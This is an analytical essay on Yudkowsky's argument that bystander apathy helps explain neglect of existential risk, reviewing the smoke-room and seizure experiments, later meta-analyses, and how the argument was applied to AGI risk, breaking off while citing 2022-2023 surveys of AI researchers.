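# Yudkowsky's argument that bystander apathy helps explain the neglect of existential risk

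## The bystander experiments and how well they have held up

The bystander effect, or bystander apathy, is the finding that people are less likely to act in an emergency when others are present than when they are alone. Social psychologists in New York first demonstrated it in the late 1960s by staging emergencies for unsuspecting students. Forty years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on the dangers of artificial intelligence, suggested in a book chapter that the effect helps explain why people do so little about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. In his account, people watch one another for signs of alarm, see none, and carry on.

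The bystander effect usually refers to a fall in each person's chance of acting when others are present. A victim cares about the chance that at least one person acts, which can rise even as each person's chance falls. If each of a thousand onlookers has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of phoning for an ambulance, somebody will almost certainly phone. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, complained that some articles and textbooks define the effect solely by the victim's chances, which most of the experiments did not measure. In his 2009 post *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky wrote that larger groups are less likely to act "not just individually, but collectively". The evidence for the collective claim is much weaker than the evidence for the individual one.

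### The smoke-filled room

In March 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in Queens, New York, and two weeks later the New York Times reported that 38 neighbours had watched for half an hour without calling the police. In *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, Manning, Levine and Collins (2007) found no evidence that 38 people had watched. They did find trial testimony that a neighbour's shout had driven the attacker off for a time. The newspaper conceded in its 2016 obituary of the killer, which Poynter (2016) quoted, that the original article "grossly exaggerated" the number of witnesses.

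The false story prompted real experiments, whose results do not depend on it. Bibb Latané of Columbia University and John Darley of New York University suspected that the number of witnesses might explain why nobody helped. In one study, published in 1968, they invited male Columbia students to an interview about life at an urban university. Each student first filled out a questionnaire in a waiting room. After he had finished a couple of pages, the researchers began pumping smoke in through a small vent in the wall. They watched through a one-way mirror, timed how long he took to report the smoke, and stopped the trial after six minutes if he had not. By then the smoke was thick enough to blur his view of the room.

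Some students waited alone, and 75% of them (18 of 24) reported the smoke. Others sat with two actors posing as participants, who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, as instructed. Only 10% of these students (1 of 10) reported it. In the last version, three real participants sat together, and somebody reported the smoke in 38% of the groups (3 of 8).

When the researchers asked the students about the smoke afterwards, those who had stayed in their seats said they had decided it was not a fire. Many took it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Several thought the experimenters had let in smog to imitate city life. Two students, from different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly.

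Latané and Darley's explanation is now called pluralistic ignorance. Each person hides their own worry and reads the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, so the whole group misjudges the danger. People may hide worry out of embarrassment, or they may simply take their cue from the relaxed people around them. Katja Grace (2021), a researcher on AI risk, reads Latané and Darley as favouring the second explanation.

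A student might also have stayed put because he expected one of the others to go. The experiment does not rule this out, but two of its results count against it as the main cause. First, someone who leaves a fire for others to report still thinks there is a fire, and these students said they did not. Second, students reported the smoke least often when they were with the two confederates, who had plainly seen it and were not going to move. Those students had no reason to suppose that anyone else would report it.

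The group result needs adjusting because three people have three chances to report the smoke. If three students ignored one another and each had a 75% chance of reporting it, the probability that none would do so is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, so somebody should report it in about 98% of groups. The observed figure was 38%. Three independent people would produce that rate if each had roughly a one-in-seven chance of reporting, which is not far from the one in ten who did so beside the confederates.

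Eight groups is a small sample, but chance can't plausibly explain a shortfall that large. Even if a lone student would report only 50% of the time, at least one of three independent students would report 87.5% of the time, and eight such groups would produce three or fewer reports only about once in 800 repetitions. Being in a group clearly made these students less responsive than three separate individuals would have been.

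Yudkowsky's wording also requires that three people together did worse than one person alone. In the smoke study they did, with 38% of groups reporting the smoke compared with 75% of lone students. But if groups and lone students really had the same chance of producing a report, a gap at least this wide in this direction would still appear about one time in fifteen. The study is a striking case of collective failure, but it is statistically fragile on its own.

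### The seizure experiment

In a second experiment, participants could not see other people's faces. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, recruited 72 students at New York University, most of them women, for what they described as a discussion of personal problems in college life. They told the students that, to spare everyone embarrassment, each participant would sit in a separate room and talk over an intercom, and the experimenter would not listen in. Only one microphone worked at a time, and every voice except the student's own was a tape recording.

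The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures when he studied hard. On his second turn he grew loud and incoherent, begged for help, said he was going to die, and choked. The recording stopped 125 seconds after the turn began. Darley and Latané measured how long the student took to leave the room and find the assistant at the end of the corridor, and ended the trial after six minutes.

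Of the 13 students who believed that they alone had heard the fit, 85% went for help before the recording stopped. The figure was 62% among the 26 who believed that one other person was listening, and 31% among the 13 who believed that four others were. The average response times for the three groups were 52, 93 and 166 seconds. It made no detectable difference whether the one other listener was a man, a woman or a premedical student who said he worked in an emergency ward.

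Darley and Latané pointed out that no student could tell how anyone else was reacting, so copying other people's calm cannot explain these results. The remaining explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act because others could act instead. The paper combines three ideas in this explanation: the duty to help is shared, so less of it falls on any one listener; the blame for not helping is also shared; and somebody else may already have gone to help.

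The students who stayed in their rooms also looked quite different from the students who sat in the smoke. They had not persuaded themselves that all was well. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and sweating palms, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought them, if anything, more upset than the students who had gone for help, and described them as still caught in indecision. So the two experiments produced a similar-looking inaction by different routes. In the smoke-filled room people concluded that there was no emergency, while in the seizure study most knew that something was badly wrong and hesitated over whether it fell to them. (The separation is not perfect. On a checklist afterwards, 20 of 65 students ticked the thought that the fit must be some sort of fake.)

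The 31% is the share of individual students who helped; each was tested alone but believed they were in a group. If five such students had really been listening, the victim's chances would have been much higher than 31%. The paper gives the chance that at least one of *n* observers helps as 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ, where *P* is the probability that each one helps. With five observers at 31%, that is 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84%. With two observers at 62%, it is 86%, and a lone observer helped 85% of the time. The victim's chance of getting help is therefore practically the same in all three situations.

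The estimated chances of receiving help suggest that a larger audience delayed help by perhaps a minute but did not prevent it. Forty-five seconds into the fit, a victim with one listener had about a 50% chance of having been helped, and a victim with five had no chance. After the first minute, the chances were high in every condition. By the end of the six minutes, all of the lone listeners had acted, compared with 62% of those who thought four others were present. If each of five listeners has a 62% chance of acting, at least one will act more than 99% of the time.

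The estimates are imprecise, however, because the 31% comes from only four students out of 13. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 9% to 61%, which under the formula gives a victim with five listeners a 38% to 99% chance of getting help. The seizure study therefore does not show that diffusion of responsibility makes a group less likely to help than one person, and it is too small to rule this out.

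### Is a victim safer with a group?

Pooling many experiments reduces the problem of small samples. In 1981, Latané and Steve Nida reviewed more than 50 studies and found that, in the great majority, individuals helped less often when others were present than when they were alone. They also concluded that a victim is generally more likely to get help when there is only one witness. Stalder re-examined their tables in 2008 and found only partial support for this conclusion about victims.

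Stalder separated studies in which bystanders knew of one another but could not communicate, as in the seizure experiment, from studies in which they could see or talk to one another, as in the smoke-filled room. For the first kind, Latané and Nida had reported no significant difference between groups and individuals. Stalder found a small averaging error in their work, which Nida confirmed. After the correction, someone helped in 89% of groups, compared with 82% of lone bystanders, a significant difference, and the victim's chance of getting help rose with group size.

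The 89% comes from the same independence formula, because these groups, too, contained only one real person. Three later studies of requests for help by e-mail or over the internet, two of which used real groups of recipients, showed the same pattern. When more people received the request, each was less likely to respond, but somebody was more likely to. Latané and Nida had argued that when bystanders cannot observe each other, only diffusion of responsibility inhibits them from helping. Stalder reasoned that if this is right, diffusion alone may be too weak to leave a victim worse off.

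The results are less clear for bystanders who could see each other. In studies with real groups, the average chance of help was 61% with one bystander, 51% with two, 49% with three and 58% with five. Latané and Nida compared all groups with all individuals and found that groups were significantly less likely to help. Stalder looked for a trend with group size and found almost none (a correlation of −0.05). He preferred his own method because statisticians now advise against reducing a quantity such as group size to two categories. He added that when larger studies count for more in the average, groups are at least as likely to help as individuals.

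Yet the two results are compatible. The averages drop by about ten points when one companion is present and then stay roughly level as more are added, a pattern that a search for a steady trend would tend to miss. The averages come from different studies, so none of them should be given too much weight. Still, they lend some support to the idea that visible companions can make a group less likely to act than one person, though by a much smaller margin than in the smoke study. They don't support the idea that groups become even less likely to act as they grow, and the largest of these real groups had five members.

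### Dangerous emergencies

The finding that individuals are less likely to help when others are present has held up. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined 105 effect sizes from studies between the 1960s and 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. The presence of others lowered helping by 0.35 standard deviations on average, a small-to-medium effect by the conventions of psychology.

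The bystander effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, and when the risk of stepping in was physical. In certain dangerous emergencies it was absent or even reversed. Fischer and colleagues give two reasons. People recognise a dangerous emergency faster and more clearly, and the resulting alarm pushes them to help. Other bystanders can also be useful, since it is safer to confront an attacker with others than alone. The effect was also weaker when the other bystanders were ordinary participants rather than confederates told to stay passive, which suggests that the famous 10% in the smoke study was partly due to the confederates staying calmer than real strangers usually would.

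In an earlier experiment by Fischer, reported in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those who sat alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who sat with a supposed fellow participant. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. If two people each had a 6% chance of helping, independently of each other, the woman would have a 12% chance of getting help, far below the 50% with one person alone. At 40% each, her chance would be 64%, well above 44%. A second bystander could therefore make her much less likely or somewhat more likely to get help, depending on how dangerous the man looked.

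In their 2011 analysis, Fischer and colleagues reported that the bystander effect was weaker in dangerous situations overall, and absent or reversed in some of them. Later authors sometimes overstate this finding. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd*, a study of how onlookers tried to intervene in that police killing, cites the analysis as showing that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies.

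More recent work on stated intentions also suggests that a diminished sense of responsibility need not lead to less help. In a Spanish experiment, *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, 806 people read about a case of partner violence as its only witness and 752 read about it as one of several. The second group rated a bystander's responsibility slightly lower (5.14 against 5.45), but the groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to help the woman or call the police. *Bystanders' willingness to assist using automated external defibrillators during cardiac arrest* did find that people were less willing to run to call for help or fetch a defibrillator when the scene was crowded. It found no such effect for using the defibrillator, which few people were willing to do in either case. Both studies asked people what they would do, so participants did not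 face the pressure that kept Darley and Latané's students in their rooms.

The best evidence on behaviour outside the laboratory comes from security cameras. In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019) analysed footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from animated disagreements to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and just under four intervened. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would intervene by 1.10, so ten more would multiply them by about 2.6. Intervention rates did not differ detectably between the three cities, although people in Cape Town feel much less safe in public.

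Philpot and colleagues defined intervention broadly, counting calming gestures and consoling the victim afterwards. Earlier studies that relied on police files or on observers in bars had produced figures from 11% to 74%, and part of that spread must come from differences in what researchers could see and chose to count. The footage also shows only whether anyone helped, so it leaves open whether each person in the crowd was less likely to act than they would have been alone. A street fight also differs from smoke in a waiting room in the two respects that Fischer and colleagues singled out. Onlookers can tell that a fight is happening without checking one another's reactions, and they are safer stepping in together.

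## What Yudkowsky argued in 2008 and 2009

Yudkowsky's argument takes up about a page near the end of a long survey of errors in human reasoning. He published the survey, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, in 2008 as a chapter of the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His August 2006 draft already contains the argument almost word for word.

Yudkowsky misreported one of the experiments. He wrote that five bystanders helped the student with the apparent seizure 31% of the time, but that was the rate for each listener who believed that four others could hear. The seizure study therefore does not support his claim that larger groups are collectively less likely to act. His argument does not depend on that claim, though. One phone call brings an ambulance, whereas reducing an existential risk takes sustained work by many people, and Yudkowsky wanted to explain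 why more of them were not doing it. That explanation depends on each person's chance of acting, and there is good evidence that other people's presence lowers it.

### The argument in the chapter

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky, "If existential risk X is real, why aren't more people doing something about it?" He gave ten possible answers before turning to bystander apathy. People may be overconfident about the future, or focus on one detailed scenario and ignore the rest. They remember no past extinction. They think history was more predictable than it was, so they expect too few surprises, and they do not realise how hard it is to prepare for a disaster without hindsight. Donors may prefer a likely success to a long shot with far more at stake, or get moral satisfaction more easily from other charities. People may take good news about a technology's benefits as evidence that it is safe.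 They have seen films in which somebody saves the world. Extinction is also so unpleasant to think about that they may look for arguments that it will not happen.

Bystander apathy then enters as "one possible component" of the answer. Yudkowsky suggested that people who ask why nobody is acting are themselves looking around for a reaction, while trying to appear unflustered. Anyone who wants the inaction explained before they respond, he wrote, "may have just answered" their own question. Step by step, the argument runs:

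1. When people are unsure whether something is an emergency, they look at how others are reacting.
2. While they look, they try to appear calm.
3. A group of worried people can therefore seem calm to each of its members, who conclude that nothing is wrong.
4. People are unsure whether existential risks are real, and they look to others in the same way.
5. So some of the inaction on existential risks may come from people watching one another.

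The account of hidden worry comes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whom Yudkowsky quotes, and the smoke experiment fits it. Yudkowsky himself added the claim that people treat existential risks the same way, and he had no data for it. Later in the chapter, he acknowledged that there was not yet any experimental work on the psychology of existential risks, and said that there should be. The question people put to him is slight evidence for his claim, since anyone who asks it is plainly using other people's behaviour as a guide. But the argument also requires that they are hiding worry, and the question does not show that. Some may not be worried at all and may mean it as a rebuttal.

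Yudkowsky called the effect a "possible component" and did not estimate how much of the neglect it explains. It could operate alongside any of the ten other answers.

The chapter's passage about existential risk, with its furtive glances and composed faces, describes pluralistic ignorance. A popular version of the argument relies instead on diffusion of responsibility, in which everyone assumes that somebody else is dealing with the problem. The chapter covers this mechanism too, along with Cialdini's advice that a person in trouble should pick out one bystander and ask that person for help. But diffusion fits the question badly. A person who leaves a danger to others already believes in it, whereas Yudkowsky's questioners doubted that the risk was real and had noticed that few people were working on it. Assigning responsibility would not help people with those doubts. They would need to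 examine the danger themselves or see that others were worried.

Rendsvig's *Pluralistic ignorance in the bystander effect* (2014) gives some formal support for emphasising pluralistic ignorance. He modelled apathetic city dwellers, bystanders who intervene whenever they believe there has been an accident, and "hesitators", who watch other people when in doubt. When he compared each model with real experiments, only the hesitators gave reasonable results.

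### How much other people's calm is worth

Yudkowsky left one step of the argument unstated. People who ask why nobody is acting often mean that the inaction is evidence against the risk. Whether it is depends on how everyone else became calm.

How much a group's calm should reassure an observer depends on how many of its members have looked into the supposed danger independently. Suppose, for illustration, that a person who has looked is three times as likely to stay calm when there is no danger as when there is, and that the observer starts out thinking danger and safety equally likely. One calm person who has looked moves the observer to odds of 3 to 1 for safety. Ten calm people who have looked independently multiply the odds by three ten times, giving 59,049 to 1. If only one of the ten looked and the other nine copied that person, the nine would have been calm either way, so their calm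 adds nothing and the odds are 3 to 1. If nobody looked and all ten have only been watching each other, the odds stay at 1 to 1.

From the outside, all three groups look like ten people sitting calmly in a room. To learn anything from them, the observer has to find out how many have looked for themselves. If three of the ten had looked independently, that would give a ratio of 27 to 1.

When people hide their worry, their calm is weaker evidence of safety, even if everyone has looked. Suppose that ten people each examine a possible danger independently. They always look calm if they find nothing, but they hide alarm so well that they also look calm 90% of the time when they find something. Each calm face multiplies the odds that there is no danger by only 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and all ten together multiply them by less than 3.

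*Logical Models of Informational Cascades* describes how people who decide one after another can reason their way into setting aside their own evidence and following the crowd, whether the crowd is right or wrong. Each person makes a sensible inference from partial information, but latecomers can mistake earlier people's choices for independent evidence when many of those people were only following others.

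Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is hiding a belief can reasonably take other people's behaviour at face value. Bjerring, Hansen and Pedersen (2014), in *On the rationality of pluralistic ignorance*, argue that it can be rational to do so. In one of their examples, every new student at a party drinks heavily, dislikes it, and concludes that the others enjoy it. Each student sees a room full of people drinking, and his only evidence that anyone is pretending is his own case. Bjerring and his colleagues think that what he sees can outweigh what he knows about himself.

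Grosz (2018), in *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, replies that the student's own case is more than opposing evidence. He compares it to learning that a red light is shining on a table that looks red, which removes the reason for thinking the table red without being evidence that it is some other colour. In his starkest example, a dictator who treats dissenters very cruelly presents a policy to thirty advisers, and all of them praise it. They would have praised it whatever they thought, and each adviser knows this from having reasoned the same way. Where speaking up risks only embarrassment, as when nobody in a class admits to being lost, Grosz finds the grounds for suspicion weaker, but he still thinks a student should suspend judgement about what the others understood. *A Logical Model of Pluralistic Ignorance* (2022) objects that arguments of this kind depend on particular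 assumptions about introspection.

Grosz's point is persuasive for anyone who privately worries about an existential risk but keeps quiet about it. That person knows from their own case that someone can look calm and still be worried. Someone who has never worried lacks this evidence and needs another reason to doubt that other people are as calm as they look.

### False alarms

The main objection to Yudkowsky's argument is that it could also explain the neglect of any false alarm. A man who believes that the world will end next Thursday can complain that people ignore him because they are all watching one another. He may be right that nobody has examined his claim and that everybody is taking their cue from everybody else, but his prediction is still false.

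Yudkowsky answered in the next section of the chapter, "A final caution", where he asked, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" In his example, a critic may call a novel about an asteroid strike dystopian or naive, but anyone who wants the annual probability of a strike has to study astronomy and the historical record. He also warned against having "too much fun accusing others of biases", because people who get good at it can find a bias in any argument they dislike. The warning applies both to people who dismiss the unworried as bystanders and to people who dismiss the worried as having read too much science fiction.

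The caution answers the objection by narrowing the argument. If other people's calm is uninformative, it shouldn't change an observer's estimate of a danger, and a one-in-a-million chance is still one in a million. The argument is useful only against the claim that a real danger would have alarmed more people by now. It fails even there when many specialists have studied a danger independently and found little in it, because their calm is strong evidence.

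Specialists can be wrong. Yudkowsky recalled that when Leo Szilard proposed that a fission chain reaction could be used in nuclear weapons, the physicist Enrico Fermi replied "Nuts!" and considered the possibility too remote to investigate. If ten colleagues had dropped the subject because Fermi dismissed it, their agreement would not have been further evidence that he was right.

### Why the effect exists

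Yudkowsky returned to the subject in April 2009 with *Bystander Apathy*, a post on the website LessWrong. The post is about why bystander apathy occurs and never mentions existential risk.

He began with an evolutionary explanation that he later rejected. In a small band of early humans, most people would have been at least slightly related to anyone in trouble, and so would have had a genetic reason to save them if nobody else could. But if three bystanders were present, the first to act would bear the burden, and the other two would get the genetic benefit without helping. This might have led to an "arms race" over who could wait the longest.

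Yudkowsky objected that a group in which nobody helps would not stay that way. The genetic benefit of a rescue, *b*, is larger than the genetic loss from helping, *c*, since people do help when they are alone. If everyone holds back, everyone gets nothing, but a newcomer who helps at once gets *b* − *c*, which is positive, so genes for helping would spread. He argued that an arms race might produce long delays, but in the experiments people simply failed to help.

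This is a good argument against a world in which nobody ever helps, but it doesn't rule out one in which each person helps some of the time. Players can do this in the volunteer's dilemma, a game in which everyone gains if at least one player makes a sacrifice. Yudkowsky also understated the role of delay. In the seizure study, most of the students who thought four others were listening did eventually go for help.

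Yudkowsky thought it more likely that the experiments put people in a situation their ancestors did not face, an emergency among strangers. He recalled that people help more when they know the victim, and perhaps also when the bystanders know each other. A reader cited Latané and Darley's 1969 article, in which 70% of pairs of friends helped, compared with 40% of pairs of strangers. The gap fits Yudkowsky's suggestion but does not need an evolutionary explanation. Friends are better at reading each other's faces, and *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024), which models how pluralistic ignorance arises, notes that it cannot occur where people can readily observe one another's inner states.

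Yudkowsky also wondered whether people are nervous about acting in public, since going first might look like a bid for status, and said he could not recall seeing shyness discussed in this context. Psychologists had discussed it, usually as a fear of looking foolish. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, show that this fear could produce a bystander effect on its own. In their model, each onlooker has some chance *r* of disapproving if a person steps in, so the chance that at least one of *N* onlookers disapproves is 1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ. The person steps in only if the hoped-for approval outweighs the risk of embarrassment. Someone who minds embarrassment twice as much as they enjoy approval will therefore step in only if the chance of disapproval is below one-third. If *r* is 12%, that chance is 32% with three onlookers and 40% with four,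 so this person would help in front of three people but not four.

Ng and Clifton compared their model with 42 earlier studies. They built it for ambiguous situations without physical danger, such as deciding whether to offer a seat to someone who may be pregnant, so we can't learn much about fires from it.

A more cynical theory is that people care only about avoiding blame and feel safe in a crowd because the blame is shared. Yudkowsky gave two reasons to doubt that this is the full explanation. First, the students in the smoke-filled room ignored a possible threat to themselves, which someone worried only about blame would still have reported. Second, he wrote that telling people about the bystander effect reduces it, even though others are no more likely to hold them responsible afterwards. The smoke experiment does support his doubt, but it has less bearing on the seizure study, where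 the danger was to somebody else and Darley and Latané themselves listed shared blame among the causes.

### Does it help to tell people?

Yudkowsky called the bystander effect one of the main cases he could recall in which telling people about a bias "actually seems able to strongly reduce it". He cited no study, but Beaman and colleagues ran a well-known one in 1978. InThinking's *Beaman et al (1978)*, a revision page for students, describes the design. Of 80 psychology students, 20 watched a 50-minute film about Latané and Darley's research, 20 heard a lecture on it, 20 heard a lecture on obesity, and 20 did nothing. Two weeks later, each student came in for what looked like an unrelated study. The student and a confederate passed a man lying on the floor, and the confederate ignored him. Of the students who had learned about the effect, 42.5% tried to help, compared with 25% of the rest.

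That is encouraging, but it is not a strong reduction. More than half of the students who had learned why people fail to help still did not help. With 40 students in each group, chance alone would produce a gap this large at least one time in ten, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall in helping to a rise of 38 percentage points. The teaching may also have made students more helpful in general without making them less sensitive to a passive companion. The study did not test this, because no student met the man alone.

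In a more recent study, *I Didn't Get That Vibe from Others*, Walmer (2026) gave some participants a lesson on pluralistic ignorance and later exposed them to an anti-immigrant remark in a seemingly unrelated session. Overall, the lesson did not change how much they confronted the speaker. Activists who had taken it were more likely to object than activists who had not, while non-activists who had taken it were less likely to object than those who had not. Walmer found this pattern hard to interpret. The result does not flatly contradict the earlier study, because challenging a prejudiced remark takes a different kind of courage from checking on a man on the floor.

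Simple reminders do not seem to reduce bystander apathy. In *Be Responsible?*, a researcher dropped eight pens near lone pedestrians, sometimes while wearing a shirt that said "Be Responsible". About 59% of pedestrians helped when nobody else was around, and 42% helped when three confederates stood by doing nothing. The shirt did not significantly increase helping, either overall or when others were present. Bickman found that a media campaign about shoplifting in a university bookstore changed what people said they would do but not how often they intervened in a staged theft.

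Bickman and Green (1977), in *Situational Cues and Crime Reporting*, had no more success with signs explaining how to report a shoplifter, but a confederate who identified the incident as shoplifting had a strong influence on reporting. That result fits Yudkowsky's account of existential risk better than anything in the teaching studies. If people are inactive because nobody has shown any alarm, one person who says plainly what is happening may prompt more action than a lecture on psychology.

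His second reason for rejecting the blame theory is therefore weaker than he supposed. Even if teaching students why people fail to help makes them more likely to help, it might work partly through blame, since they have just lost a good excuse for doing nothing.

Yudkowsky ended the post by asking how a crowd would behave if everyone knew that everyone else had been told about the bystander effect. The answer probably depends on what causes the effect. If the cause is pluralistic ignorance, the knowledge should help, because nobody would treat the others' calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. If the cause is diffusion of responsibility, the knowledge could backfire, because each person could expect the others to step forward. Research on what bystanders know about each other's knowledge suggests that such expectations matter. Researchers quoted in The Psychologist advise people asking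 for help by e-mail to choose carefully between "cc" and "bcc", since the choice determines what recipients know about one another.

### Strangers on the internet

The next day Yudkowsky followed up with *Collective Apathy and the Internet*, on why large groups find it hard to respond constructively to problems they meet online. He suggested that human instincts for working together evolved among people who knew and depended on each other. Online, people belong to groups of unknown size, made up of strangers who do not talk in real time and cannot see each other to exchange a meaningful glance. Nobody is likely to single out one inactive member among thousands, and an anonymous member has no reputation to lose by doing nothing.

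Anonymity could also make it easier to act, if people hold back because they are afraid of looking foolish, as Yudkowsky had suggested the day before. *How to reverse the Bystander Effect* (Jarrett, 2012) describes research on a third possibility, that people can become more helpful in front of onlookers when something reminds them of their social reputation. This is closer to the remedies Yudkowsky proposed.

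Yudkowsky wanted websites to show a video of someone asking for help, along with the names and photographs of the first people who gave it. Helpers would get a video of thanks to display on their own pages, and could see how many others they had recruited. Organisers could offer bounties for small tasks whose completion anyone could check. Most of these ideas make helpers visible, which ought to counter pluralistic ignorance, while the bounties give people a specific task. He did not claim that these measures would be enough, and called organising strangers online an "open, unsolved problem".

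Some readers thought he had exaggerated the problem. One pointed out that Reddit users had banded together over a mistreated cat, and that a group called Anonymous had run the best-known online campaign of the time, against the Church of Scientology. Another said that open-source programmers had already largely solved the problem. The first reader also observed that the successful campaigns each responded to a single outrageous incident and took little of anyone's time. Ending world hunger has neither advantage, the reader noted, and neither do most existential risks.

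## How the argument was applied to AI, and Katja Grace's dissent

At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference in New York on the future of AI, Yudkowsky listed the bystander effect among the reasons people misjudge the risk of extinction. The American journal The New Atlantis reported that he ended by asking why the country spent millions on football and so little on threats to humanity's existence. In August 2010, a LessWrong user called XiXiDu asked him a harder version of the question.

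### Why weren't the experts alarmed?

XiXiDu's post, *Should I believe what the SIAI claims?*, was about the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the research charity Yudkowsky co-founded. XiXiDu donated to it but felt unable to judge its claims about the danger of superhuman AI, and so looked at how better-informed people behaved. The novelist Vernor Vinge, the economist Robin Hanson and the inventor Ray Kurzweil had all written about superhuman AI, yet none of them was "running amok" to warn the public. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, had not signalled his support either. XiXiDu asked why they were so quiet if Yudkowsky was right.

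Yudkowsky replied, in part, by asking whether XiXiDu knew what pluralistic ignorance was. He also mentioned Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to simple questions after hearing everyone else give them. He was responding there to XiXiDu's doubts about an interpretation of quantum mechanics, but he went on to describe another part of the post as pluralistic ignorance based on the silence of the science-fiction writer Charles Stross.

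This was only a partial answer, because XiXiDu had picked people who might well have examined the danger themselves. It mattered whether they were more worried than they seemed, and others in the thread knew something about that. Carl Shulman reported that the philosopher David Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100 and took the possibility of disaster seriously. Chalmers had not said so in public, and probably would not have for some time without an invitation to speak at the 2009 summit. He reported a stigma around the topic, which he blamed on science fiction and the early failures of AI. Hanson had told Shulman that he put the existential risk from AI somewhere between 1% and 50%. Another commenter quoted an essay in which Vinge listed human extinction as a possible outcome.

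So some experts who seemed calm were not. Chalmers fits the theory best, though he is only one case, and the account of him is second-hand. Others may have had good reason to be calm. One commenter cited Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher, who reportedly thought the field needed at least another couple of decades of progress before anyone should try again to build human-level AI.

The LessWrong community suspected outsiders of hiding their worry, but some of its own members may have been hiding doubts. Readers upvoted XiXiDu's post even though many of them thought it was poorly written, and some said they only wanted to start a discussion. But one commenter guessed that a significant number of members shared XiXiDu's doubts, and that some kept quiet for fear of ridicule.

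### No fire alarm for AGI

Yudkowsky relied much more heavily on the smoke experiment in a 2017 essay, where he argued that there is no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He was answering people who said AGI was too far away for safety research to be useful yet and proposed starting the research when AGI was closer.

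He began by noting that smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false. (He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding that there was a fire.) Yet people who hesitate over smoke will leave when an alarm rings. If doubt about the fire were holding them back, they should hesitate even more over the alarm. He concluded that they mistake a fear of looking foolish for uncertainty about the fire. The alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge: everyone knows that it has gone off, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, so nobody loses face by leaving.

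There are other solutions to the puzzle. One reader pointed out that schools drill children to respond to fire alarms. Another said that he felt more doubtful about alarms than about smoke, and normally ignored them. Students in the smoke experiment were much more likely to report the smoke when they were alone, but a student alone had neither calm companions to reassure him nor anyone to be embarrassed in front of, so the experiment does not settle the matter.

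Yudkowsky then argued that nothing short of AGI itself could serve as an alarm, because people would be able to explain away every earlier sign. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. If the people closest to a breakthrough cannot see it coming, everyone else is even less likely to. Milestones in AI are ambiguous too. When a computer beats the world champion at chess, it may mean that machines have become more intelligent, or that chess takes less intelligence than people thought.

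He also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had much basis for saying so. At one conference, a panel of famous AI researchers mostly agreed that it was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested putting away dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and scoring 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. A few months later there was an unexpected breakthrough on the puzzles, although it fell short of 80%.

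Some researchers had said they would believe AGI was close once they could see how to build it, their own work no longer felt difficult, or a machine's conversation impressed them. Yudkowsky thought these signs would all come too late, and he treated the last as equivalent to already having AGI. A reader later asked whether ChatGPT was therefore an AGI, since it seemed pretty smart in conversation. So for at least some people, machines have reached that milestone without ending the argument, as Yudkowsky expected would happen with the earlier signs.

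Anyone waiting to feel certain will therefore wait too long. Yudkowsky suggested a test for people who think there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years but feel too unsure to act. The test is to imagine that everyone on Earth gave the same estimate and agreed on what to do about it. If acting would then feel very different, something other than uncertainty about the date was holding them back. The test is imperfect, because widespread agreement on a plan would also be some evidence that the plan was good.

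The essay goes well beyond the 2008 chapter, in which bystander apathy was one of many possible reasons for inaction. Yudkowsky now claimed to know what the hesitation consisted of, predicted that no event would dispel it before AGI arrived, and told people to start work at once. He also relied on pluralistic ignorance alone, whereas in *Collective Apathy and the Internet* he had given diffusion of responsibility equal weight. The prediction is the riskiest addition, since it would be wrong if alarm about AI became respectable well before AGI. The advice does not depend on any psychological claim, and Yudkowsky supported it with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that if astronomers knew aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today.

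### Worried in private?

In April 2023 Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the Singularity Institute's later name), used the bystander effect to explain why machine learning researchers were doing so little about the danger from AI. He had survey figures that Yudkowsky lacked in 2008. In a mid-2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading conferences, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the long-term effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". In an early 2021 survey of people working on long-term questions about AI at six organisations, including OpenAI and DeepMind, 91% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what people intended.

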